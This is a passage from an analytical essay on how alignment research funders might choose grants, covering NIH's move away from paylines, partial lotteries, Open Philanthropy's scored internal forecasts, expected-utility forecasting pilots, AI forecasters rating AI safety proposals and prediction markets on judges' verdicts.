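NIH has also moved away from relying on small differences in score, but it leaves the choice to officials. Some of its institutes used to publish a payline, a score cut-off for funding. For example, an institute with a payline at the 12th percentile would normally fund applications that scored 12 or better. NIH ended the practice in early 2026. Adams, Aklin and colleagues explain in *NIH Institute and Center Director Perspectives* that directors now weigh scientific merit alongside NIH's mission, the balance of the programme, the applicant's career stage, geography and the budget.

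In August 2026 NIH proposed to withhold the overall scores as well. Under the plan, set out in *Your Feedback Wanted on Proposed Changes to Reporting Peer Review Outcomes* (2026), applicants would learn only whether reviewers had put their applications in the top 25% ("Most Competitive"), the next 25% ("Competitive") or the rest ("Not Discussed"). Programme staff, institute directors and advisory councils would not see the overall scores either, but everyone would still get the written critiques and the scores on individual criteria. NIH took comments until 13 October.

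NIH deliberately made the bands wide so that they would not act as new paylines. If an institute can fund 15% of applications and takes them all from the top band, its officials must choose three out of every five applications in that band. Fang and colleagues had suggested that NIH choose among the best 20% either by lottery or according to its priorities, and NIH's proposal is close to the second option.

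Officials can use information that a draw does not use. They can avoid funding the same experiment twice, or notice a strong argument in a critique that the score did not reflect. The few grants that NIH used to make despite very poor scores are some evidence that staff can do this well. But discretion also leaves room for favouritism and political pressure. Anthony Letai, who directs the National Cancer Institute, listed "alignment with Administration priorities" as one thing he would consider. Without overall scores, an advisory council would find it harder to notice that a director had passed over the best application in a band for one near the bottom. To audit a lottery, the council would only have to check the threshold decisions and the draw.

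### Drawing lots among alignment proposals

In alignment, the threshold would be the weak point. The researchers in TASTE agreed only slightly more often than chance about which proposals were better, and a lottery cannot correct mistakes about which proposals qualify for it. If 30 of 100 proposals are good, and reviewers pass 80% of those and half of the others, 59 enter the draw, about the same share as at the Academy, and on average 41% of the winners will be good. With no review, 30% would be. If reviewers still passed 80% of the good proposals but only a fifth of the others, the figure would rise to 63%. Improving the screening is therefore worth more than debating how to choose among the proposals that pass.

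The Academy's criteria include feasibility and past work, which would also cause problems in a pre-paradigmatic field. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) gives the example of a study of how AI-driven news systems serve a small language. The study has no dataset or agreed measure of success, so a panel could reasonably call a rival study of an English-language system more feasible, and the lack of earlier research would keep the small language from being studied. A proposal on a new kind of alignment failure with no benchmark would be at the same disadvantage, and a lottery could not help if the proposal were rejected before the draw. A funder could admit any proposal that one well-qualified reviewer was willing to defend in writing. MIRI might have passed under that kind of rule in 2016.

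A lottery could also increase the time spent on reviewing by attracting more applications. If 500 people apply and three reviewers spend an hour on each application, screening takes 1,500 hours. A two-day meeting of ten reviewers to rank the applications that pass adds 160 hours. A lottery that replaced the meeting but doubled the number of applications would raise the total from 1,660 hours to 3,000. Language models make the problem worse by making it easy to write an application that looks adequate.

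The Academy limits each person to one application per round and makes rejected applicants wait before reapplying. An alignment funder could copy both rules. In a model that Carnehl and colleagues describe, such a wait discourages people from submitting weak projects when they expect to have better ones later. But the funder then has fewer applications to choose from and may have to lower its standard to spend its budget.

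Alignment grants also differ far more in size than the Academy's. Even at Leeds, which capped proposals at £50,000, the first one drawn used up the remaining money. A lottery that included both a $36 million grant to Redwood and a six-month stipend for a newcomer would make little sense.

A further difficulty is that fundable proposals can differ greatly in value. Suppose there are ten, nine worth 1 unit each and one worth 20, with money for three. A draw would include the exceptional proposal 30% of the time and produce 8.7 units on average. Reviewers who put it in their top three just half of the time would produce an average of 12.5. The more a field depends on a few outstanding projects, the less skill reviewers need to beat a draw.

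Some proposals could do harm, for example by making AI systems more capable without making them safer, or by publishing an attack that nobody can yet defend against. The Academy's criteria do not cover this, so a harmful proposal that passed would be as likely to win the draw as any other. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of noticing the danger. A majority will notice it half the time, but at least one will notice it 88% of the time, so it is safer to act on a single objection. But if each reviewer also wrongly objects to 10% of harmless proposals, 27% of these will receive at least one objection. The funder should therefore investigate objections before the draw instead of treating each one as a veto.

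The Academy considers its method suited to small, experimental grants and has not extended it to its other schemes, apart from seed funding for early-career researchers. The nearest equivalent in alignment would be equal stipends for newcomers to try out an idea, with established groups and unusually large requests left to ordinary review. A funder that drew 100 winners from 200 acceptable applicants could later check how many winners and losers were still doing alignment research. If 70% of the winners and 50% of the losers were, the comparison would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If reviewers had scored all 200 before the draw, the funder could also check whether the applicants they rated highest had done better than the rest.

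## Open Philanthropy's scored forecasts about its own grants

Reviewers who score proposals before a lottery leave a record that the funder can later check against results. Open Philanthropy's grantmakers have kept a more explicit record since early 2016 by writing down the probabilities they assign to events related to their grants. *Internal Forecasts* explains that they started doing this so they could later check how accurate their expectations had been. Coefficient Giving, as the foundation is now called, says its grantmakers still often make these forecasts.

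A numerical forecast makes clear how likely the forecaster thinks an outcome is. In 2016 Open Philanthropy wrote that there was a "strong chance" it would renew its grant to MIRI. One reader might take that to mean 60% and another 90%, so nobody can use the sentence to judge the writer's accuracy.

Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, describes how the system worked:

1. The grant investigator, the staff member who looks into a possible grant, writes an internal document recommending it. An optional section asks for forecasts, each with a probability, a claim and a date.
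2. If the foundation approves the grant, staff copy the forecasts into a database.
3. When the grant comes up for renewal, or after the date has passed if it does not, the investigator marks each forecast true, false or "not assessed".
4. The database shows each investigator how often events happened at each level of confidence.

A recommendation usually contained three to eight forecasts. Examples include a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two more European countries by 2018, and an 80% chance that the foundation would want to renew a grant.

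### The 2022 review

By 16 March 2022, staff had made 2,850 forecasts. Of the 1,345 that were due, they had marked 743 as true or false. The table groups Prieto's figures into wider bands.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| 20% or less | 86 | 17% |
| Over 20%, up to 40% | 133 | 33% |
| Over 40%, up to 60% | 251 | 53% |
| Over 60%, up to 80% | 224 | 67% |
| Over 80%, up to 90% | 41 | 83% |
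| Over 90% | 8 | 63% |

Staff forecasts were well calibrated except in the top band, where only five of the eight events that staff considered nearly certain happened. If each event had a 90% chance of happening, three or more failures would occur only about 4% of the time, so the overconfidence is probably real. But the three failures could have come from one grant that went wrong, and eight forecasts are too few to show how overconfident staff were.

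Prieto published no separate result for AI grants. About a quarter of the foundation's programme areas had average Brier scores no better than forecasting 50% every time would have earned, and outsiders cannot tell whether AI was one of them. No later accuracy figures appear to be public, although Tereick (2024) wrote in *New Grantmaking Program* that the foundation's forecasting team would occasionally publish what it learned from the internal forecasts. In February 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund, but that fund paid for other people's forecasting work.

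### What a Brier score of 0.217 means

Suppose a grantmaker gives a 70% chance that a team will hire two engineers this year, and a 20% chance that an AI company will adopt the team's method within three years. If the team hires the engineers and no company adopts the method, the Brier scores are

(0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04,

which average 0.065. If a company does adopt the method, the second score becomes (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and the average rises to 0.365. Someone who said 50% both times would score 0.25 whatever happened.

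Exaggeration makes the expected score worse. A grantmaker who believes the team has a 70% chance of hiring the engineers, and says so, can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Claiming 90% would raise the expected score to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

Open Philanthropy's average was 0.217. For comparison, Prieto gives 0.21 for untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament about world events, and 0.150 for users of the forecasting website Metaculus. Both groups answered different questions from Open Philanthropy's staff and could update their forecasts, which the staff did not do.

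The average Brier score has three components. Prieto (2022), in *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, a set of slides for a workshop, gives them as

miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250 = 0.217.

Uncertainty depends only on the share *b* of events that happen. It equals *b*(1 − *b*), which reaches its maximum of 0.250 when *b* is one half. Here 51% happened, so the uncertainty was almost exactly at that maximum.

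Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the probabilities staff stated and how often the events happened. Staff scored 0.004, and the square root of that is about 0.06, so the typical gap was about six percentage points. With this many forecasts, even perfectly calibrated staff would have scored about 0.002 by chance.

Resolution is the average squared gap between how often events happened at each level of confidence and how often they happened overall. Events that staff gave a 10% chance or less happened 11% of the time, which is 40 points below the overall 51%, so those forecasts added a lot of resolution. Events that staff gave a 40% to 50% chance happened 46% of the time, which is only 5 points below the overall rate, so those forecasts added almost none, although there were more than three times as many of them as in the lowest group.

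Perfect foresight would have produced a resolution of 0.250, and the staff achieved about 15% of that. Prieto's figures imply an AUC of roughly 0.71, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.54 for NIH's scores. NIH's reviewers had a harder task, though, because they were comparing applications that had all scored well. A grantmaker can score above 0.5 just by knowing that hiring an analyst is easier than changing government policy.

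### Why staff knew how unsure they were

People can learn calibration quickly. *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* (Muehlhauser 2016) describes an online class in which two beginners started out grossly overconfident and were perfectly calibrated on the last set of questions. Someone who finds that they are right only 65% of the time when they feel 80% sure can start saying 65% without learning anything new about the subject.

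Resolution requires knowledge of the subject. To move a forecast from 50% to 85% and be right, an investigator has to learn something that distinguishes the grantee from others. Most of the staff's forecasts took seconds or minutes, and Muehlhauser suspected this was why they had so little resolution. Prieto was unsure whether spending more time on them would be worth it.

Another possible explanation is that investigators chose to forecast the outcomes they were most unsure about, which would fit with half of the scored forecasts lying between 40% and 70%. Or perhaps nobody could have predicted the outcomes much better. Each question had only one forecaster, so the data cannot distinguish between these explanations. A second forecast on the same questions, from a colleague, an outside reviewer or an AI model, would have given some idea of how much better the staff could have done.

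According to Prieto, staff did not seem to become more accurate over time, although improving accuracy was one of the main reasons for making the forecasts. This is only weak evidence that feedback doesn't improve accuracy, because investigators often waited years for a result and the questions may have become harder.

Good calibration is still useful to the people who approve grants, because they can expect things an investigator gives a 30% chance to happen about 30% of the time. But it does not help them choose between grantees, since an investigator who gave every grantee a 51% chance of meeting its main milestone could be perfectly calibrated.

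### The same person writes and marks the forecast

The investigator usually wrote the question, gave the probability and later decided whether the event had happened. Prieto warned that staff might unintentionally choose easy questions or mark doubtful cases in their own favour. Changing the outcome recorded for a 70% forecast from false to true improves its score from 0.49 to 0.09. About 60 such changes, or 8% of the scored forecasts, would account for the entire difference between 0.217 and 0.250.

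Prieto saw practical obstacles to bringing in outsiders. Much of the information is confidential, the questions are very detailed, and an outsider who pressed grantees for answers might damage the foundation's relationship with them. A colleague from another team could avoid most of these problems by using the investigator's notes to re-mark a random sample of 50 forecasts. If the colleague and the investigator disagreed on only one or two, the foundation could trust the rest.

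Easy questions can also produce good scores, even when the forecasts are marked honestly. Someone who gives a 95% chance to events that happen 95% of the time gets an excellent Brier score of 0.0475 with no resolution. Prieto was worried about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being informative once people are rewarded for doing well on it. If Coefficient promoted grantmakers for low Brier scores, they would soon choose easy questions, such as whether a grantee will still exist next year. A funder could prevent this by having a colleague choose the questions.

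Another weakness is that many forecasts had no result. Of the 1,345 forecasts that were due, 487 were overdue for marking, mostly because the grant was still active and might be renewed. Investigators had marked another 115 "not assessed", for example because the wording was vague or checking would have taken too long. The overdue forecasts would have to average about 0.30, much worse than the scored ones, to bring the combined score up to 0.25, so they probably would not eliminate the staff's advantage. They could still change the calibration results, since active grants may have gone better than those that had ended.

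A forecast can also help a grant win approval, because it appears in the document recommending the grant. An investigator who wants approval may write 90% when they believe the probability is 70%. The expected penalty is 0.04 on that forecast, or 0.002 on an average of 20 forecasts, and the forecast is scored years after the grant is paid. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) acknowledged that staff might have little incentive to be accurate because forecasting was a minor part of their work, although many colleagues could see who had made each forecast. Investigators inflating their forecasts to win approval might explain the failures among the near-certain forecasts, but ordinary overconfidence would produce the same pattern.

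### Milestones, value and the grants that never happened

Most of the questions were about whether a grantee would do something, such as hire staff or publish papers. In his slides, Prieto used the Global Priorities Institute, which was hosting his talk, as an example. One forecast gave a 40% chance that the institute would run a workshop on forecasting existential risk, and he marked it true because he was speaking at that workshop. The result does not show whether the workshop was worth holding.

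This limitation is hard to avoid. Muehlhauser wrote that most of the foundation's questions were imprecise because it was nearly impossible, or took far too much effort, to precisely state the factors that mattered most to a decision. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it relies more on intermediate goals where the final aim is hard to measure, as with reducing the risk of a catastrophe. Alignment funders also have a final aim that is hard to measure.

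The forecasts also had short horizons. About half covered two years or less, and only 13% covered four years or more. The longer forecasts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, which would be encouraging for a field with slow feedback if the questions were equally difficult. But as Prieto pointed out, staff may have made long forecasts only when the outcome seemed predictable.

Every forecast also counts equally in the average, whether it concerns a new office or the result the grant depends on. An investigator could do well on five trivial questions, badly on the crucial one, and still get a good score.

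The database covers only approved grants, so it cannot show whether the foundation turned down better ones. It also cannot show what a grant changed. Suppose an investigator says a team has an 80% chance of releasing a safety tool with the grant, and would have a 70% chance without it because another donor might fund the work. By this estimate, the grant raises the chance of release by ten percentage points. Only the 80% forecast can be tested against later events, because nobody can observe what the team would have done without the grant.

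A funder could learn from forecasting what rejected applicants will do. Several alignment funders support similar work, so some applicants will carry on with other money or in their spare time. If the investigators expected 20% of the rejected projects to produce a useful result and 45% did, the funder would know it was underestimating the people it turned away. Including rejected applicants in the forecasts would also reduce range restriction.

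Nobody has shown that Open Philanthropy's forecasts led to better grants. According to Prieto, some staff saw little value in writing the forecasts because the forecasts had so little connection with decisions. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, an online post by a former top-ranked user of the prediction site Manifold, makes a similar complaint about forecasting in general. The head of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that its work had informed important decisions, but that much of the evidence was confidential.

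### Questions for an alignment grant

In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million over five years to help Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, start an alignment research centre. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) gives a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of the foundation's technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation.

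The forecast has a number and a date, which makes it better than "strong chance". But it joins two conditions, so if it failed, the score alone would not show which condition had failed. One condition was a spending target, and the foundation's money would provide more than half of it, about $1.1 million a year. The other depended on the opinion of the foundation's own advisers. Neither condition was about the quality of any particular research.

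The table gives invented questions an alignment grantmaker might ask, with a better version of each. The better versions would all have the same deadline, say 31 December 2028.

| Poor question | Problem | Better question |
|---|---|---|
| Will the team make good progress on detecting deception? | Two honest people could mark it differently | Will its detector catch at least 80% of the deceptive models that an outside group builds to test it, with false alarms on no more than 5% of honest ones? |
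| Will the team publish a paper? | Nearly certain, and bad work can pass | Will researchers with no link to the team publish a result that depends on its code? |
| Will we want to renew the grant? | The investigator helps to decide the answer | Will two named outsiders who have not seen the forecast both recommend renewal? |
| Will the theory turn out to matter? | No date and no test | Will the theory correctly predict, in writing and in advance, the result of an experiment on a real model? |

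The better questions still measure proxies. The investigator can make this visible by giving a probability for each step between the project and its intended benefit. For example, if the detector has a 60% chance of passing its test, and a developer has a 30% chance of adopting it if it passes, the chance of both is 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%. The next step is for the detector to work on a far more capable system, which nobody can check by 2028. The investigator should still write down a probability for this step, because much of the case for the grant depends on it and colleagues can challenge the estimate before the money goes out.

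Such a record can hold grantmakers accountable for their predictions. Suppose an investigator gave four milestones an 80% chance each and the grantee missed all of them. If the milestones were independent, that would happen in only about one in 600 grants. They seldom are, since losing one key researcher could make the grantee miss all four. The investigator would therefore have to explain what happened before asking for a renewal. The misses would not prove that the grant was a mistake, and reviewers would still have to look back at the research itself to judge its value.

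The record can also be used to test a funder's claim that its failures were long shots, a defense Open Philanthropy might have made of its grants to MIRI. If the funder makes 100 independent grants and gives each a 5% chance of a specified success, it should see about five successes. If its probabilities were right, it would see one or none only about 4% of the time, so that result would cast serious doubt on them.

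Judging an individual grantmaker takes a long time, because a funder would need roughly 60 forecasts made at 80% confidence to have an 80% chance of detecting that the grantmaker's forecasts at that level come true only 65% of the time. A whole programme can collect data much faster. With three to eight forecasts per grant, Coefficient's 226 AI safety grants in 2025 would have produced about 680 to 1,800 forecasts. If their deadlines resemble those in the 2022 review, about three-quarters will be due by the end of 2028, and Coefficient could then publish a separate score for its AI safety grants.

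## Forecasting the outcomes of proposals before funding them

Open Philanthropy's staff forecast the results of grants they were already recommending, and the forecasts had little influence on which grants the foundation made. A funder could instead collect forecasts about every proposal and use them to choose. The Good Science Project, which campaigns for better science funding, argues that reviewers implicitly predict success whenever they score a proposal, but get no feedback on their accuracy. If three reviewers put the chance of reaching a milestone at 25%, 50% and 85%, the funder can see at once how much they disagree, and after enough projects it can tell which reviewers are too pessimistic or too optimistic. It can also check whether its own choices are too cautious. If an agency says it wants bold research but the average forecast for its grants is 80%, it is probably choosing safe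 projects.

### Multiplying probability by value

The most predictable projects are often the least worth doing, so a funder also has to consider how valuable success would be. Ordinary peer review tends to mix the likelihood of success with its value. Wu (2023), in *Risk and Reward in Peer Review*, notes that reviewers can let feasibility outweigh importance in their overall scores, and that panel discussion lowers scores more readily than it raises them. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking*, found that NIH renewed riskier grants at markedly lower rates. They found this on all four of their measures of risk, including how far investigators had moved from their earlier work. The penalty was larger for new investigators.

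The economists Chiara Franzoni and Paula Stephan proposed a remedy in 2021. A reviewer names the main outcome a project could have and, if there is one, a secondary outcome. The reviewer then gives each outcome a probability and a value, for example from 0 to 100. The funder multiplies the two numbers for each outcome and adds the products:

expected utility = P₁ × u₁ + P₂ × u₂.

Secondary outcomes can be important in exploratory work. The team behind IceCube, a neutrino detector at the South Pole, first put its instruments in ice that turned out to be too shallow and full of bubbles. The team then realised that the misplaced instruments were extremely good at detecting exploding stars.

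Here are two invented alignment proposals. The safe one would extend an existing test for deceptive models to newer models and release the data. The risky one would seek a theory of how goals form during training, and might produce a useful measurement technique along the way.

| Proposal | Outcome | Probability | Value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Working test | 90% | 20 | 18 |
| Safe | Useful dataset | 80% | 5 | 4 |
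| Risky | Correct theory | 15% | 100 | 15 |
| Risky | Measuring technique | 40% | 25 | 10 |

The risky proposal scores 25 and the safe one 22. A reviewer who considered only the main outcomes would have preferred the safe one, scoring it 18 to the risky one's 15.

A small forecasting error can reverse this result, though. If the theory's chance of being correct is 10% instead of 15%, the risky proposal's total falls to 20 and it loses. A funder would need results from about 360 such projects to have an 80% chance of detecting that forecasts of 15% should have been 10%. The method is most useful when proposals differ greatly in value, since it keeps reviewers from dismissing a very valuable project merely because it is unlikely to work.

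Franzoni and Stephan would use the method only where reviewers know enough to give meaningful probabilities. A 20% estimate based on a technique that has worked one time in five produces the same total as a 20% estimate that a reviewer has made up. Forecasts about theoretical alignment research will often be closer to the made-up estimate.

Bento (2025), in *Bias in Grant Peer Review*, registered a field experiment on whether the method changes reviewers' scores. Each of 133 proposals was to go to four reviewers. Three would use the standard form, and the fourth would list outcomes, values and probabilities before filling in the same form. The fourth reviewer would be whoever joined last, which is a weakness because people who join late may differ from those who join early. The experiment compares only scores, so it can't show whether the method selects better research.

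### The 2023 pilot

In 2023 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy organisation in Washington, and the forecasting website Metaculus tried a version of this method on five life-science proposals for focused research organisations. These are temporary nonprofits set up like start-ups to solve one technical problem. Each organisation would need about $50 million and five years. According to Metaculus, the public, subject experts chosen by FAS and three professional forecasters could all answer the 30 questions about the proposals.

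Wu and Dworkin (2023) explain in *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding* how FAS adapted the method. FAS staff worked with the applicants to define two outcomes for each proposal. For each outcome, forecasters estimated its probability if the project received funding and rated its scientific and social impact from 1 to 10. Each point represents twice the impact of the point below, so a 9 represents 16 times the impact of a 5. FAS chose this scale because a few projects produce much of the benefit of science, and a linear scale leaves little room to distinguish them from the rest. After the projects end, forecasters can compare their probabilities with what happened and their impact ratings with the judgment of an expert panel.

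One proposal was to check whether antibodies that researchers use to detect human proteins bind to the right ones. In Metaculus' *Assuming the antibody characterization FRO is funded by 2025*, 14 forecasters gave the project a 38% chance of testing the antibodies for 15,000 proteins before 2031. In Metaculus' *What will be the average impact score*, 12 forecasters expected a scientific impact of 5.65 and a social impact of 5.4. The two average about 5.5, between "high" and "very high" on the FAS scale. A 38% chance of that score is worth about as much as a certain score of 4.1, or "moderate".

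This calculation converts the scores back into impact before multiplying. Taken literally, Wu and Dworkin's formulas multiply the probability by the score itself, which defeats the purpose of the doubling scale. A 10% chance of a 9 would then count for less than a guaranteed 1, although its expected impact is about that of a guaranteed 5.7. The online version of their formula for two outcomes also subtracts a term for the chance that both occur. That term should cancel out, and subtracting it would cut the safe proposal in the example above from 22 to 4. A funder copying the method should correct both problems.

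The pilot also shows how much a funder has to simplify. The method gives no value to outcomes that nobody listed. FAS did not ask forecasters to value a failed project, though a clear failure can save other scientists from trying the same thing. It also assumed that nobody else would achieve the outcomes without the money, which is plausible for projects that neither universities nor companies want to do. Wu and Dworkin acknowledge that the method gets harder when grantees may change direction, because reviewers have many more outcomes to consider. It therefore fits poorly with the freedom that the Howard Hughes Medical Institute gives its investigators.

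It is too early to score the main forecasts. Forecasting on the proposal in Metaculus' *Antibody Characterization through Open Science* (2023) closed at the end of 2023. Even a five-year project that began the next day would have two years left in December 2026. The antibody milestone is due by the end of 2030, and the panel's verdict on its impact is due in 2032. If the project was not funded by 2025, forecasters will never learn whether 38% was a good estimate, because the question was conditional on funding. The same is true of any proposal a funder rejects, so scores from this kind of review will have the same problem of range restriction as NIH's.

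### An AI forecaster and 18 AI safety proposals

FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* describes a much faster exercise, from August 2026, on proposals from AI safety itself. FutureSearch makes an AI forecaster. AI forecasters are usually leading language models inside a program that guides them through a long research process (Alexander 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). FutureSearch chose the proposals and the questions, ran its own tool and wrote up the results, so it had a commercial interest in the exercise looking useful.

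The forecaster assessed 18 proposals that were open to donors on 31 July. For each, it estimated the chance that someone outside the project would publicly act on the project's new work by the end of 2028. It made three estimates, assuming the donor gave nothing, part of the money or the full amount. It ran an average of 78 searches per proposal. The 54 forecasts cost $57 in total, while the funding requests came to nearly $16 million.

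| Project | Outcome by the end of 2028 | Donor gives nothing | Part | Full amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 members of parliaments outside the US publicly back its campaign | 39% | 54% ($250,000) | 70% ($1m) |
| Transluce | Two leading AI companies or government institutes document using its tools in official tests | 21% | 25% ($500,000) | 31% ($1.96m) |
| Understanding Trust | Two safety organisations or researchers adopt its theoretical work | 22% | 28% ($50,000) | 33% ($144,000) |
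| Timaeus | Two outside safety organisations or researchers use or extend its methods | 46% | 47% ($150,000) | 49% ($589,000) |

The forecaster gave Timaeus, a research nonprofit, a better chance of success than Transluce or Understanding Trust at every level of funding. But the forecaster expected a donor's $589,000 to raise that chance by only three percentage points, because Timaeus would probably achieve the outcome anyway. A donor who ranks proposals by their chance of success will tend to fund outcomes that would have happened without the grant, so the useful number is the difference between the forecasts with and without it.

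Estimating that difference is hard because winning a grant is evidence that a project is good. Suppose 60% of fully funded projects succeed and 20% of unfunded ones do. If half of that gap exists because donors pick stronger teams, funding raises the chance of success by only 20 points. FutureSearch therefore told its forecaster to estimate the effect of the donor's decision, allowing for other donors who might fund the project instead.

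The size of the gift matters too. Understanding Trust, a project on how AI systems could justify trusting their successors, gains 11 points for $144,000, or nearly 8 points per $100,000. Transluce gains about half a point per $100,000. A donor would have to value Transluce's outcome about 15 times as highly for the two grants to be equally good. That might be reasonable, since leading AI companies routinely using better tests could matter a great deal, but a donor can't determine that from the forecasts.

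FutureSearch used uptake as a stand-in for value because people can check uptake but disagree about value. But a correct theory may find no users for ten years, while a fashionable tool that gives false reassurance may spread quickly. The measure also leaves out private use. Transluce says that many people use its tool Docent, and Anthropic mentioned the tool when it released Claude 4, but the forecaster could count only use that the companies documented. The thresholds also differ between projects, so a 39% chance of 250 signatures and a 21% chance of two documented uses can't be compared directly. FutureSearch warned that its forecaster gave little weight to red flags that barely affected the outcome, even where a donor would care about them.

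FutureSearch compared three of its forecasts with those of Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, on the same questions. The two forecasts for Transluce were close. For ControlAI, Claude gave a 55% chance without the donor's money and FutureSearch gave 39%, apparently because Claude accepted the campaign's own count of supporters. For the GPAI Policy Lab, which works on ways to verify how developers train AI models, Claude gave 28% and FutureSearch gave 11%. Claude had found favourable evidence about the lab that FutureSearch had missed, including that its chief executive sits on a scientific panel advising on the EU's AI Act.

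On two proposals out of three, the forecasters differed by 16 or 17 points, about as much as the average effect of full funding across all 18 proposals (14 points). The estimated effects still have some value, because a forecaster who is too pessimistic about a project will be too pessimistic at every level of funding, and subtracting one forecast from another removes some of that error.

Nobody can check the effect of funding on a single project, but a partial lottery would let a funder check the average effect by comparing winners with losers, as in the British Academy's trial. The forecaster's averages were 33% without the money and 47% with it. A funder would need about 180 winners and 180 losers to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, which is 20 times as many proposals as FutureSearch judged.

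### How well AI systems forecast research

There is more evidence about AI forecasts of single experiments. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods of jailbreaking a model. The task was to predict, from descriptions with the results removed, which idea had done better on most of the paper's tests. The team trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs, gave it a tool for finding earlier papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs that each included an idea published after the model's training data ended. It was right 77% of the time. Models without this training did about as well as guessing.

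The comparison with people was much smaller. The team gave 45 pairs on language models to 25 researchers, with five on each topic, one of which was alignment. The majority vote of the five was right on 22 pairs (49%) and the trained model on 29 (64%). The seven-pair difference could be luck, although the scoring was stricter for the model, which got no credit if it changed its answer when the team swapped the order of the ideas. The human result may matter more to funders, because the researchers knew their topics and spent about nine minutes on each pair, yet their majority vote was no better than chance.

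Published papers may contain clues about which idea won, so Wen and colleagues also tested their trained model on 33 unpublished comparisons from a separate project, in which researchers had spent about 100 hours implementing each new idea. The model was right on 21. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

Leading models performed close to chance at predicting which proposals the TASTE researchers would prefer. Wen and colleagues' system had thousands of past results to learn from, with a clear winner in every pair. An alignment funder could use a similar system to estimate whether a new method of detecting deception is likely to beat existing ones on a given test. That estimate would not show whether doing well on the test makes future systems safer, and there is no archive of 6,000 answers to that question on which to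 train a system.

AI systems have improved greatly since then at forecasting public events. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from luck. A year earlier they had won by 20. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found a similar tie on its own benchmark in July. He works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

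A funder would need to choose a bot carefully, because a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points per question. The events in such contests also usually attract plenty of news coverage and happen within months, which gives developers a lot of feedback. By contrast, a small team's research plan may have almost no public record, and its result may be years away. AI forecasters may still prove good at predicting research outcomes, but FutureSearch's 18 forecasts won't provide evidence until the end of 2028.

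### Betting on what judges will later say

All these forecasts need an event that someone can check. Gooen (2018), in *Prediction-Augmented Evaluation Systems*, suggested forecasting the result of a careful evaluation instead. Careful evaluation is expensive, so the evaluators examine only some of the cases, and forecasters predict what they would say about all of them. Alignment researchers have discussed a version for grants that would work like this:

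1. The funder names judges whose opinion of research it trusts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and John Wentworth were the names in one discussion.
2. It opens a prediction market on each proposal. A share pays $1 if the judges approve of the proposal and nothing if they don't, so a price of 70 cents implies a 70% chance of approval.
3. It funds the proposals with the highest prices.
4. The judges study a random sample of all the proposals. The funder pays out on those markets, then cancels the others and returns the stakes.

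Since nobody knows in advance which proposals the judges will study, traders have a reason to be accurate about all of them. With 200 proposals and 20 hours of study for each, judging all of them would take 4,000 hours and judging a tenth would take 400. The sample has to include proposals the funder turned down, or traders would have little reason to be accurate about those.

An experiment on the forecasting site Foretold tested the idea on claims about the Industrial Revolution. Forecasters predicted what the researcher Elizabeth Van Nostrand would conclude about the claims, and she then checked a random sample. Forecasters from her intellectual circle predicted her conclusions quite well. Money spent on them was about 72% as effective at reducing uncertainty as the same money spent on her own research. Hired online workers did worse than her initial guesses, which suggests that forecasters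 need to know how the judge thinks. The experiment was small, and Van Nostrand saw some of the forecasters' comments before reaching her verdicts, which may have influenced her towards their predictions.

*AI Safety Research Futarchy* describes an attempt to use prediction markets to choose alignment projects for a mentoring programme called MARS. Instead of using judges, it averaged the predicted chances of several yes-or-no outcomes. One outcome was whether the project would lead to a post that gained at least 50 upvotes within a month on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. Anyone can check this quickly, but readers may upvote a post because it is entertaining or because they already agree with it, so the market would favour projects that suit the forum's taste.

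At the other extreme, *Quick proposal* suggests that experts score grants five to ten years later. By then they would know much more about what the work had achieved, but few people would trade on a result so far away. Suppose a share costs 60 cents and a trader is sure it is worth 70. After seven years the trader can expect a gain of 17%, while a savings account paying 4% a year would have earned 32%, so nobody would bother to correct the price. Judging the proposals within a few weeks removes this problem, but traders would then be predicting only the judges' opinion of a plan.

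Markets with few traders are also easy to manipulate. An applicant who wants a $200,000 grant for a proposal the judges would reject could spend $2,500 on shares to push up the price. If the judges study one proposal in ten, the applicant's expected loss is $250. The funder could multiply the stakes by ten, but the expected loss would still be only $2,500, far less than the grant. Traders in a busy market would profit by betting against the applicant, but in a market with a dozen traders, it might be that none of them had read the proposal. The funder could ban applicants from trading, though their friends could still trade for them.

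A funder could avoid both problems by paying AI forecasters instead of running a market, which would cost around $3 per proposal by FutureSearch's figures. It would first have to show that the forecasters could predict these particular judges, and the results from TASTE make that doubtful. Applicants could still write what they thought the judges wanted to read.

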